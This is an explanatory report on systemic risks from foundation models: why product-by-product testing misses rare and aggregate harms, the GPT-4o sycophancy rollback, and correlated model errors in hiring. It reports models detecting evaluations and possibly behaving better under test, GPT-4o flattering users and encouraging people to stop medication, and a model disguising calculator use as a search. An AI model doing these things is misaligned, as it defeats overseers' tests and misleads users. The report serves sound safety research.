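# Systemic risks from foundation models and the limits of product-based regulation

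## What are systemic risks and product-based rules?

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that other companies then adapt to many uses. Such models can cause aggregate harm, which becomes visible or serious only when the effects of many deployments (uses of a model in a particular product, organisation or setting) add up. Much of safety law applies to products one at a time, so it can fail to prevent aggregate harm even when every product deserves approval.

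Public consultation shows how this could happen. Before a government agency makes a rule, it often invites comments, which its staff read to learn what people want and how strongly they feel. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical agency that checks everyone's identity, so nobody can comment under several names. Then AI writing tools become common. Each comment still comes from a real citizen, follows the agency's rules and contains nothing the chatbot's developer would want to block. But staff are used to treating a fluent, well-argued comment as a sign of effort or knowledge, and one now takes only a minute to produce. They could misread public opinion even though every comment is admissible, and if a million arrived, they could not read them all. Testing the chatbot would show only that it works as a writing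 tool.

That agency is hypothetical, but researchers have measured a similar pattern in science. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, searched 41.3 million research papers for work that used AI. The University of Chicago's *New Research Shows How AI Tools Are Expanding Individual Capabilities* reports that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't and receive nearly five times as many citations. It also reports that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics that science as a whole studies by 4.63% and cuts engagement between scientists by 22%. The study covers all AI tools, not only foundation models, and scientists who take up AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways. It is therefore stronger evidence that individual gains and collective losses can occur together than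 of how much AI causes either.

### How one model reaches thousands of products

Older AI programs mostly did one job each, such as ranking search results or playing chess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make more general models. They first pre-train a model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. They then refine it for particular kinds of work. EU law calls the result a general-purpose AI model, defined by its "significant generality" and its ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently.

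People use a foundation model through a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access, content filters and other software. A legal rule can apply to the model, the system, or what somebody does with the system.

Two more companies often stand between a model's developer and the public. For example, a developer trains a model and sells access to it over the internet, a software firm uses it to build a customer-service chatbot, and a bank puts the chatbot on its website. The same model may also be running in a tutoring program, a tool that summarises doctors' notes and a rival bank's chatbot at the same time. Lawyers call this sequence of developer, builder and user the value chain. Each company in the chain has only some of the relevant information. The developer seldom learns what happened to a customer who acted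 on a wrong answer, and the bank cannot inspect the training data.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it and many others build products on their models. A flaw in a popular model can therefore appear in all of these products at once. The developer can also fix the flaw in all of them at once if it still runs the model on its own machines. But some developers publish a model's weights (the numbers set by training that determine its output) for anyone to download, and nobody can recall those copies.

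Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that almost a billion people used general-purpose AI. By September, OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users.

### How product-based rules work

Product-based regulation judges each product separately, usually before sale, against requirements tied to its intended purpose. For example, EU law treats a program that marks possible tumours on X-ray images as a medical device.

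The manufacturer first writes down what the program is for, which patients it suits and who should operate it. Nearly everything later, including the risk class, depends on this statement of intended purpose. Software that informs a diagnosis falls into at least the second of four classes, and higher classes face stricter scrutiny.

EU product laws state their requirements in general terms and leave the detail to technical standards. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) explains the usual method of risk assessment. The manufacturer lists the ways the product could hurt someone, rates each for severity and likelihood, and places it on a grid, typically three by three or five by five. The most severe and likely risks need a remedy. The manufacturer first tries to design the danger out, then adds protective measures, then warns the user. It must show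 that the benefits outweigh any remaining risk. Standards can be very exact about how to prove such things. One EU specification for tests that diagnose HIV and similar conditions sets the number of experiments, who should administer the test and the scores it must reach. A company that follows the officially adopted standards gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it has met the legal requirements those standards cover.

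Then the manufacturer must demonstrate all this through a procedure called conformity assessment. For the X-ray program, an independent organisation called a notified body examines the technical file and the company's quality controls and issues a certificate. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product, which allows it to be sold throughout the EU. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement that the product complies, not a government award. After sale, the manufacturer must keep watching for problems and update its risk file when they appear. National authorities carry out market surveillance, in which they can inspect products, demand corrections and order dangerous products off the market.

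The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies the same sequence to AI systems used for purposes it classes as high-risk, such as education or ranking job applicants. It differs in asking companies to consider fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination, as well as physical safety. Another difference is that, for most of the uses on its high-risk list, the company that makes the system carries out the conformity assessment itself.

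Drug approval is stricter because a public agency makes the decision. In the United States, a company tests a new compound in the laboratory and on animals, then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before giving it to people. The first trial, usually on 20 to 100 volunteers, looks for a safe dose. The second, on up to several hundred patients, looks for signs that the drug works and for common side effects. The third, usually on 300 to 3,000 patients, compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company submits the results, and FDA staff weigh the drug's benefits against its risks for the condition the label will name. After approval, doctors, patients and the company report side effects, and the agency can change the label or withdraw its approval.

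Both procedures assess whether a product, used for a particular purpose, is safe enough for the people it will affect. This has kept many dangerous products from reaching the public, but each assessment covers only one product. An antibiotic can pass every trial because it cures the patients in them, while prescribing antibiotics across a whole country breeds resistant bacteria. A trial that compares two groups of patients cannot detect that effect. Foundation models pose a further difficulty because they have no single intended purpose.

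### Systemic risk in finance

The term "systemic risk" comes from bank regulators, who faced the problem long before AI developers did. In *What Is Systemic Risk*, Kaufman and Scott (2003) define it as the chance that a whole system breaks down, not merely individual parts, and later writers often repeat this definition. They add that the evidence for systemic risk is correlation, since many banks failing together, unlike a single bank failing, suggests that something is wrong with the system.

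The term "systemic risk" is used for three different ideas. The simplest is a big shock that hits most of the economy at nearly the same time. The second is a chain reaction, in which Bank A defaults on its debt to Bank B, the loss exceeds B's capital, B then defaults on Bank C, and so on. The later banks can default without having done anything wrong. The third is a common shock, which can spread even if the banks owe each other nothing. When one bank suffers a loss, investors pull their money out of all the banks with similar holdings before they know which are sound.

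The chain reaction makes the better story, but Kaufman and Scott found little evidence for it in American banking. When Continental Illinois, the country's seventh largest bank, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent to it. The government protected all the creditors. Congressional staff later worked out what would have happened otherwise: even if creditors had lost 60 cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss, only 27 banks would have become insolvent. The rest had enough capital to absorb the blow. Trouble did spread from bank to bank, but almost exclusively to banks that held similar risks and faced the same shock. (Kaufman and Scott wrote five years before the crisis of 2008, which gives some reason to doubt their low estimate of chain reactions. It did nothing to weaken their point about similarity.)

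The common shock is the idea from finance that applies most directly to foundation models. Two hospitals that have never exchanged data can make the same mistake in the same week because they use the same model. Finance is less helpful for understanding slow harms, such as a gradual loss of skill or of variety in research, because these may never cause a sudden breakdown like a bank run.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk" for AI

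Writers on AI have borrowed the term and use it for two rather different things.

One sense of "systemic risk" is the severe danger that a single, very capable model might pose. The AI Act uses the term in roughly this sense, and its legal definition ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The EU's code of practice for developers, published in July 2025, specifies four such risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. Most of these harms could come from one malicious user with one model, or from one badly behaved model.

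The other meaning is harm that arises from widespread use. Bengio and colleagues use the term this way and note that the EU's usage differs. In their glossary, systemic risks come from the way AI changes human behaviour, organisations or social structures, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". Their examples are labour market disruption and people's weakened ability to think and choose for themselves. They discuss weapons, hacking and manipulation under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions, so none of the four risks that the EU's code specifies is systemic in their scheme.

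A position paper, *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), makes nearly the same distinction, using the terms "catastrophic" and "accumulative". The paper argues that focusing on vivid disasters and identifiable incidents leads people to overlook harms that build up through daily use, such as the effect of repeated reassurance from a chatbot. It uses the comparison with social media to suggest mechanisms to investigate, and doesn't assume that repeated use of AI is harmful.

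Much of the literature mixes the two meanings. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, screened 1,781 documents, selected 86 and sorted the risks in them into 13 categories. Warfare and loss of control appear in the list beside discrimination and the erosion of democracy. Uuk and colleagues adopt the AI Act's definition, yet they conclude that systemic risks from AI rarely have a single source and tend to be cumulative, which fits widespread use much better than it fits one dangerous model. (They catalogued what academics had written and did not judge how plausible any of it was.)

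From here on, "systemic risk" mainly means harm from widespread use, except where the legal term is at issue. This harm is not fully separate from the extreme dangers. Bengio and colleagues define "passive loss of control" as a situation in which people rely on AI so broadly, for decisions and other important functions, that human control weakens. That outcome is an extreme danger, but it comes about through ordinary use by a great many people and can happen without any model doing something a tester would flag. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also point out that a society needs working agencies and some shared understanding of the facts to respond to a sudden AI disaster, and the slower harms from widespread use weaken both.

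### Four criteria and four levels

Regulators need a way to tell systemic harms from other harms that affect many people. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) drew four criteria from a comparison of definitions used in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. The first is scale, meaning that the harm reaches a large part of the system. The second is collective harm, meaning damage beyond the sum of what individuals suffer, as when a court can no longer trust the documents put before it. The third is irreversibility. For example, updating a biased model does not undo years of exclusion from jobs or credit. The fourth is complexity, meaning that the parts of the system are connected, so effects cascade in ways nobody can fully predict.

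Hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, illustrate how the criteria apply. ChatGPT once wrongly connected a Norwegian man with the murder of children. This harmed him gravely, but Hacker and colleagues would not call the risk systemic as long as such cases remain exceptional. In their view, it would become systemic if plausible falsehoods were so common that people lost trust in sources of information generally.

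The criteria are a useful list of things to look for, but they are still loose as a test. Hacker and colleagues set no thresholds and do not settle how many criteria a risk must meet, and all three problems they try out (large-scale discrimination, hallucinations and environmental damage) qualify. The criterion of collective harm also leaves a hard case open. If a rare failure injures a thousand unconnected people out of a billion users, the total harm is serious, but it is only the sum of separate injuries and may meet no criterion except scale.

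Hacker and colleagues also distinguish four levels at which systemic risk can arise:

- A single model. A leading language model has a bias, and because companies use it for hiring, lending and content moderation, the same bias turns up in all three. When many decision-makers rely on the same model or on very similar ones, the result is a monoculture.
- Several models. Financial firms use different models that learned from similar data. In a crisis the models recommend similar trades, the firms move as a herd, and prices swing further than they otherwise would.
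- A model and a platform. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of people without their consent, at scale, on the social network X. The model made the images and the platform gave them an audience.
- A model and an institution. A police force uses software that predicts crime from past records. If the records reflect old prejudices, so does the decision about where to send officers, and the pattern becomes entrenched in who ends up convicted.

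Some of these examples are more relevant to product-based rules than others. With Grok's images, the product itself was plainly at fault, and a competent inspection of it could have caught the problem. Predictive policing predates foundation models and does not require one. The biased language model and the trading models that act as a herd are harder for an inspector to catch, because each deployment may look acceptable by itself. A small bias in one firm's hiring tool can fall within tolerance, and a trading model that sells in a falling market may be doing what its owner wants.

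## Why can a model pass its tests and still cause harm at scale?

Before releasing a model, a developer runs it on a set of test questions and looks for bad answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines eight public test sets, which have between 250 and 2,100 questions each. After release, people may ask the same model billions of questions, so a failure too rare to turn up in the test can still happen every day. A test of any size would miss other failures, because it measures the wrong thing or because the harm takes longer than one conversation to develop.

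### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on an unknown share p of questions, and a tester tries n questions picked at random. Each answer has a chance of 1 − p of being fine. If the trials are independent, the chance that all n answers are fine is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants to know how large p could be before a clean run would be surprising. By convention, a result is surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening, so the borderline value of p satisfies

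(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. (It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower. It means that a model with a higher rate would have produced a clean run less than one time in twenty.)

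Medicine has used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications. Drug-safety specialists apply it to side effects not seen in trials. If none of the 3,000 patients in a large trial suffers liver failure, the drug could still cause it in one patient in 1,000.

The numbers below are illustrative and don't describe any real model. They assume that people hold a billion conversations a day with it.

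| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |

A model can pass 10,000 trials without a failure and still have a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. If the true rate is one in a million, a test of that size has a 99% chance of finding nothing, yet a model that handles a billion conversations a day will fail about 1,000 times daily. Whether that is too many depends on the failures. A thousand bad recipes matter much less than a thousand people wrongly told to stop taking insulin. Scale doesn't make any single conversation more dangerous, so an assessor who considers one user at a time could easily rate a one-in-a-million failure as negligible without calculating how many failures it produces across all users.

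Kaur argues that small tests still work well for common failures. Excluding a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 answers without a failure, whereas excluding a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. The popular AdvBench test has 520 questions, so a perfect score is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. Kaur wants developers to publish that upper bound instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful output.

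Even that bound can be too low, because test questions are seldom independent. Test writers often produce many variants of one template, and a model that handles one variant safely will probably handle the others safely too. By Kaur's rough correction, if 10,000 questions come in groups of 25 variants, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 2,900 independent questions. The bound then rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 10 in 10,000.

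### What a bigger test would not find

The rule of three applies only to the kind of question in the test. Real users may ask very different questions, and a test with no failures puts no upper bound on how often the model fails on those. Kaur compared two widely used safety tests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test questions resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is partly deliberate, because the tests imitate attackers and most users are not attackers. No large public collection of real attacks exists to compare the tests with.

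Some harms also develop only over time. Someone might talk to a chatbot every night for half a year and gradually stop calling friends, even if every reply is kind and accurate. Testers who score replies individually won't find this harm no matter how many they score, because no single reply contains it.

Testers also can't sample uses they haven't thought of. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, particularly for models whose abilities depend on the prompt and on the tools connected to them. They find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

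Products also change after testing, as developers retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to new tools. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several versions of GPT-5. For the typical kind, the rate changed more while a single version was in service than it did between versions. OpenAI was adjusting the models' instructions during that time, which may explain some of the change. Whatever the cause, anyone relying on the original test is relying on results for a product that has since changed.

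The last difficulty is specific to AI. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each kind of traditional test as tests, against 5.4% of real conversations. The clues it used were often crude, such as exam-style wording. A model that can spot a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples on tests of whether it would scheme or cheat, compared with 0.018% in real use. If a model does behave better when it detects a test, adding questions only measures its test behaviour more precisely.

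### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered and agreed with users too much, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI explained what happened briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI makes such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of the user and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

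The company then ran its usual checks. Its offline evaluations, fixed sets of questions covering areas such as maths, coding and personality, "generally looked good". It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. The safety checks that could block a launch concentrated on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the launch checks measured sycophancy. Yet OpenAI's own guidelines for how its models should behave, the Model Spec, have a whole section against it, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025).

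Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy as such. OpenAI chose to rely on good quantitative results over the unease of a few experienced people, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was probably weaker evidence than it looked. It counted thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the new reward signal had just trained the model to earn them. A good result could therefore mean that the training had worked, even if the answers weren't good for anyone.

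The update began reaching users on Thursday 24 April and had reached all of them by Friday. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) reports that users soon posted examples of ChatGPT endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop their medication. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing a Bloomberg report, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old model back first and paying users later on Tuesday.

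ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI did not report in either post-mortem how many of them received a harmful reply, so nobody outside the company can say how much damage ChatGPT did in those few days.

The flattery was so common that a few dozen test questions would probably have exposed it if someone had checked the answers for flattery. Thousands more questions of the same kind without that check wouldn't have helped. OpenAI also admitted that it had not focused on people who asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen much less of a year earlier. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems with a model's personality or honesty as grounds for blocking a launch.

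Users caught the fault because it was widespread and often funny, so examples spread fast online. Dai and colleagues point out that many serious faults affect only a small group of people, in ways that would not spread online. Such a fault could last much longer.

### Can developers forecast what they have not seen?

Developers can reply that, at least for rare failures, they can extrapolate from a small test because it provides more information than the number of failures. A model's output is partly random, so it may answer the same question safely 999 times and harmfully the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests when they took one answer per request, but it complied at least once with 74% of them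 when they took 10,000 answers per request.

To forecast rare failures, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability p that each test question draws out a harmful behaviour. This estimate is useful even if the tester never sees a failure, because it distinguishes a question with a p of one in 500 from one with a p of one in a billion. Engineers similarly estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

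The calculation converts each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. It then takes the ten highest scores in the test. Let S(ψ) be the share of questions that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, suggests that for many distributions the top end follows a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative because high scores are rare. Among n questions after release, the riskiest should score about as high as the level that only one question in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives a forecast for that score,

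ψ = −(ln n + b)/a,

and reversing the conversion turns it back into a probability.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write many thousands of questions asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast the riskiest of 90,000 questions from only 900, and 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous direction to be wrong in. (For speed, most of these runs measured how likely the model was to produce one particular sentence of instructions, not any useful instructions at all. A smaller run that sampled whole answers also forecast well.)

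A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer who learns that a harmful answer is likely somewhere in the next 90,000 questions can fix the model before release. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the test questions come from the same distribution as the real ones and that users don't adapt their questions to the model's weaknesses. Their experiments also never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, whereas going from 1,000 test questions to a billion real ones is a factor of a million. They expect the line to hold that far, but checking would have been too expensive.

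Later work gives some reason to doubt this method. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried it on real ChatGPT prompts labelled toxic in WildChat, a public dataset. They measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. The forecast can go wrong if the line bends beyond the tested range, or if the test set lacks the kind of question that turns out to be worst. Suppose one question in 100,000 is of an unusual and dangerous kind. A test of 1,000 questions will probably contain none, so the line will describe only the other kinds, but a billion real questions will contain about 10,000. If common questions carry little information about the unusual ones, a better forecasting method won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its worst failures become easier to predict,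 which has worked in small experiments.

Other researchers have found ways to measure rare failures with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of a model, collect its harmful answers, and then correct for how much less likely the original model is to give them. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly querying the original model. They also found that innocent rewording of a question can change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk for another. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the odds of endlessly long answers with as few as 200 trials. They used computer-generated prompts, and they warn against reading their figures as rates in actual use.

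OpenAI has gone furthest towards realistic test questions. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues take past ChatGPT conversations, delete the old model's last reply and have the new model write another. They count the misbehaviour in the new replies to forecast how often it will occur after release, then compare the forecast with what happened. The study used about 1.3 million conversations. When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed substantially, the forecasts were right about whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

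This method improves on the usual tests, but a few of its forecasts were far off. In one case, it forecast that the model would use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 cases per 100,000. The true figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same, mainly because many of them hardly changed. It also simulates only one reply at a time, and draws on what people asked the previous model rather than what they will ask the next one.

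Even this method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. In a billion messages a day (again an illustrative number), a failure slightly rarer than that would happen almost 5,000 times a day.

### Harms that no single test contains

A developer with enough money could keep lowering that limit. A rare failure happens in a particular conversation, and a person who read that conversation could recognise it. A bigger test or better-chosen questions would make it more likely that someone will find it.

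Other harms arise from the combined effect of many conversations, even if none is harmful by itself. The narrowing of research topics that Hao and colleagues linked to AI use could arise this way. Suppose 100,000 scientists ask a chatbot what to work on next, and it recommends the same promising field to most of them. A grader who read the replies one by one could pass them all. Someone would have to compare the replies to notice that scientists were crowding into one field. If the scientists had used five rival chatbots that all favoured the same field, each company could search its own records and find only a modest number of people who had received good advice.

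## What happens when many organisations rely on similar models?

A job candidate whom one firm wrongly rejects can apply to another. This helps only if the second firm's software makes different mistakes, and nobody can find that out by testing either firm's software on its own.

To check, researchers put the firms' results in a failure matrix. Each row is a person and each column is a decision-maker, such as an employer, a bank or a diagnostic program. A cell is 1 if the decision-maker got that person wrong and 0 if it didn't. The average of a column is that decision-maker's error rate, which an ordinary product test estimates. A row of all 1s means that every decision-maker got that person wrong.

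Suppose three firms each wrongly reject 20% of good candidates. If they all reject the same people, 20% of good candidates are rejected by all three firms. If their errors are independent, that share is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%. It can be zero if every good candidate is accepted by at least one firm.

| Where the errors fall | Each firm's error rate | Rejected by all three, per 1,000 good candidates |
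|---|---|---|
| On the same people | 20% | 200 |
| Independently | 20% | 8 |
| Never on one person three times | 20% | 0 |

An auditor who tested the firms one at a time would get the same result in all three cases.

Correlated failure means that different systems fail on the same cases more often than chance would produce. For two systems with error rates p₁ and p₂, and a correlation ρ between their errors, the chance that both fail on the same case is

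p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two systems each err 20% of the time, both err on the same case 4% of the time if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), 12% if the correlation ρ is 0.5, and 20% if they always fail together (ρ = 1).

### Commercial systems that fail together

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way of studying AI products together rather than one at a time. It used records from 2020 to 2022 on nine commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Three of the systems judged whether a text was positive or negative, three recognised spoken commands, and three classified the emotion on a face. On all eleven datasets, the three systems for the task failed together more often than expected from independent errors. On one set of spoken digits, the systems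 had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%.

The systems improved over those years, but mostly for people who already had a working alternative. When a system improved, 27% of the errors it could have fixed were in cases that both its rivals had got wrong, but these cases made up only 10% of the errors it did fix. On one dataset, Amazon's system fixed 78 cases that no other system had got right, but began to fail on 78 others that no other system got right. No company is responsible for the people whom every system fails, and Toups and colleagues point out that a company usually can't see its rivals' decisions, so it may not know which of its errors leave people without a working alternative.

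One explanation is that some cases, such as mumbled recordings, are hard for any system. Toups and colleagues found some support for this, since the systems failed together more often on photographs whose emotion human labellers disagreed about. But the systems also failed together on some photographs that nearly all the labellers agreed about. For difficulty alone to explain the results, about a quarter of all cases would have to be roughly 3.5 times as error-prone as the average. The systems may also have shared training data or components, but their makers disclosed too little for anyone to check.

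Human experts also fail on the same cases. Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two AI models on 656 images of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' results overlapped even more than the models' did. However, the models' overlap varied with skin colour, while the dermatologists' did not vary significantly. On the darkest skin, both models failed on the same image 8.2 percentage points more often than independent errors would predict, and on the lightest skin, 1.5 points less often. Independent errors are therefore a useful baseline, but they do not describe how people made these decisions before AI.

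### Do language models from different companies fail differently?

Those systems were older and narrower than today's foundation models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 language models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

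On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the other, where most questions had nine wrong options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

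Models can share errors more often than chance would predict because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, just as two students who have never met may fall for the same trick question. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Comparing agreement across pairs of models is therefore more informative than comparing it with chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more in their errors. Accurate models also agreed more with each other, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and design.

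Better models make fewer errors, so the number of people whom every system fails can decrease even as the remaining errors become more alike. That similarity makes a second opinion from another leading model less useful than the number of companies in the market would suggest.

Kim and colleagues then simulated how this could affect job applicants. Twenty language models from five companies scored 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. In each simulated market, up to 20 firms advertised the same job. Each firm chose a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants its model scored highest. If the firms' choices had been independent, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all 20 would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. In the simulation, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere.

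If all 20 firms had used one model, they would all have interviewed the same quarter of applicants and excluded the other 75%. Mixing the models removed most of that exclusion but still left about 60 times the 0.3% expected from independent choices. Some of the excluded applicants had résumés that were a poor fit for the job, and careful human recruiters would have repeatedly turned them down too. The 0.3% figure also assumes that firms pick applicants at random, which is not a desirable way to hire.

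Later studies tested whether buying from different suppliers solves the problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared how pairs of models judged the same true and false claims. The correlation between their errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but pairs from different families both accepted a false claim almost as often (8.9% of the time, against 9.8%). This is because a modest fall in ρ shrinks only the second term of the formula above, leaving the overlap that would occur even if errors were independent.

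With three or more systems, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them fail together. For example, three firms might each reject half of all applicants, with every pair rejecting the same person a quarter of the time, as they would if they decided independently. Markets with different outcomes can fit these figures. In one, a quarter of applicants are accepted everywhere and the rest are rejected by exactly two firms, so nobody is rejected by all three. In another, a quarter are rejected by all three and the rest by exactly one.

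Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved this in general and measured how much it matters in practice. He gave maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including leading models of mid-2026. Based on the correlations between pairs of models, he expected all 67 to fail on 2.3% of the problems, but they all failed on 5.2%. That figure comes from only 17 of 330 problems (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%), and a few errors in the official answers could account for part of it, because correct responses to those problems would be marked wrong. Chen also found that multiple-choice tests can hide joint failure. When he asked graduate-level science questions without answer options, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them.

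### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to real applicants, which leaderboards and simulations don't show. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people between 2018 and 2022.

Applicants played short online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to compare applicants' results with those of at least 50 people already doing the job. The model then either recommended each applicant or didn't. Positions drew 2,404 applications on average, so Bommasani and colleagues treat a missing recommendation as a rejection, though they couldn't see whom the employers hired.

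Different employers seldom used exactly the same model, but their models were indirectly connected because pymetrics kept each person's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. Someone who played badly one afternoon could be assessed on that result by one employer after another for most of a year.

Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation at all. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, and ten independent decisions at that rate would shut out only about 0.02% of people. (This is a rough calculation, since some positions were stricter than others. Bommasani and colleagues allowed for that and still found more rejection everywhere than independence predicts, however many positions people applied to.)

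Bommasani and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. In that experiment, candidates were rejected repeatedly about as often as they would be if each decision were independent. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of repeated rejections in the pymetrics data may therefore be specific to centralised screening. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the experimenters deliberately made their fictitious candidates about equally attractive. Real applicants differ in ability, and recruiters who never spoke to each other would still tend to reject the same weak ones. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of ability, so they can't say how many of the people rejected everywhere would have done the job well.

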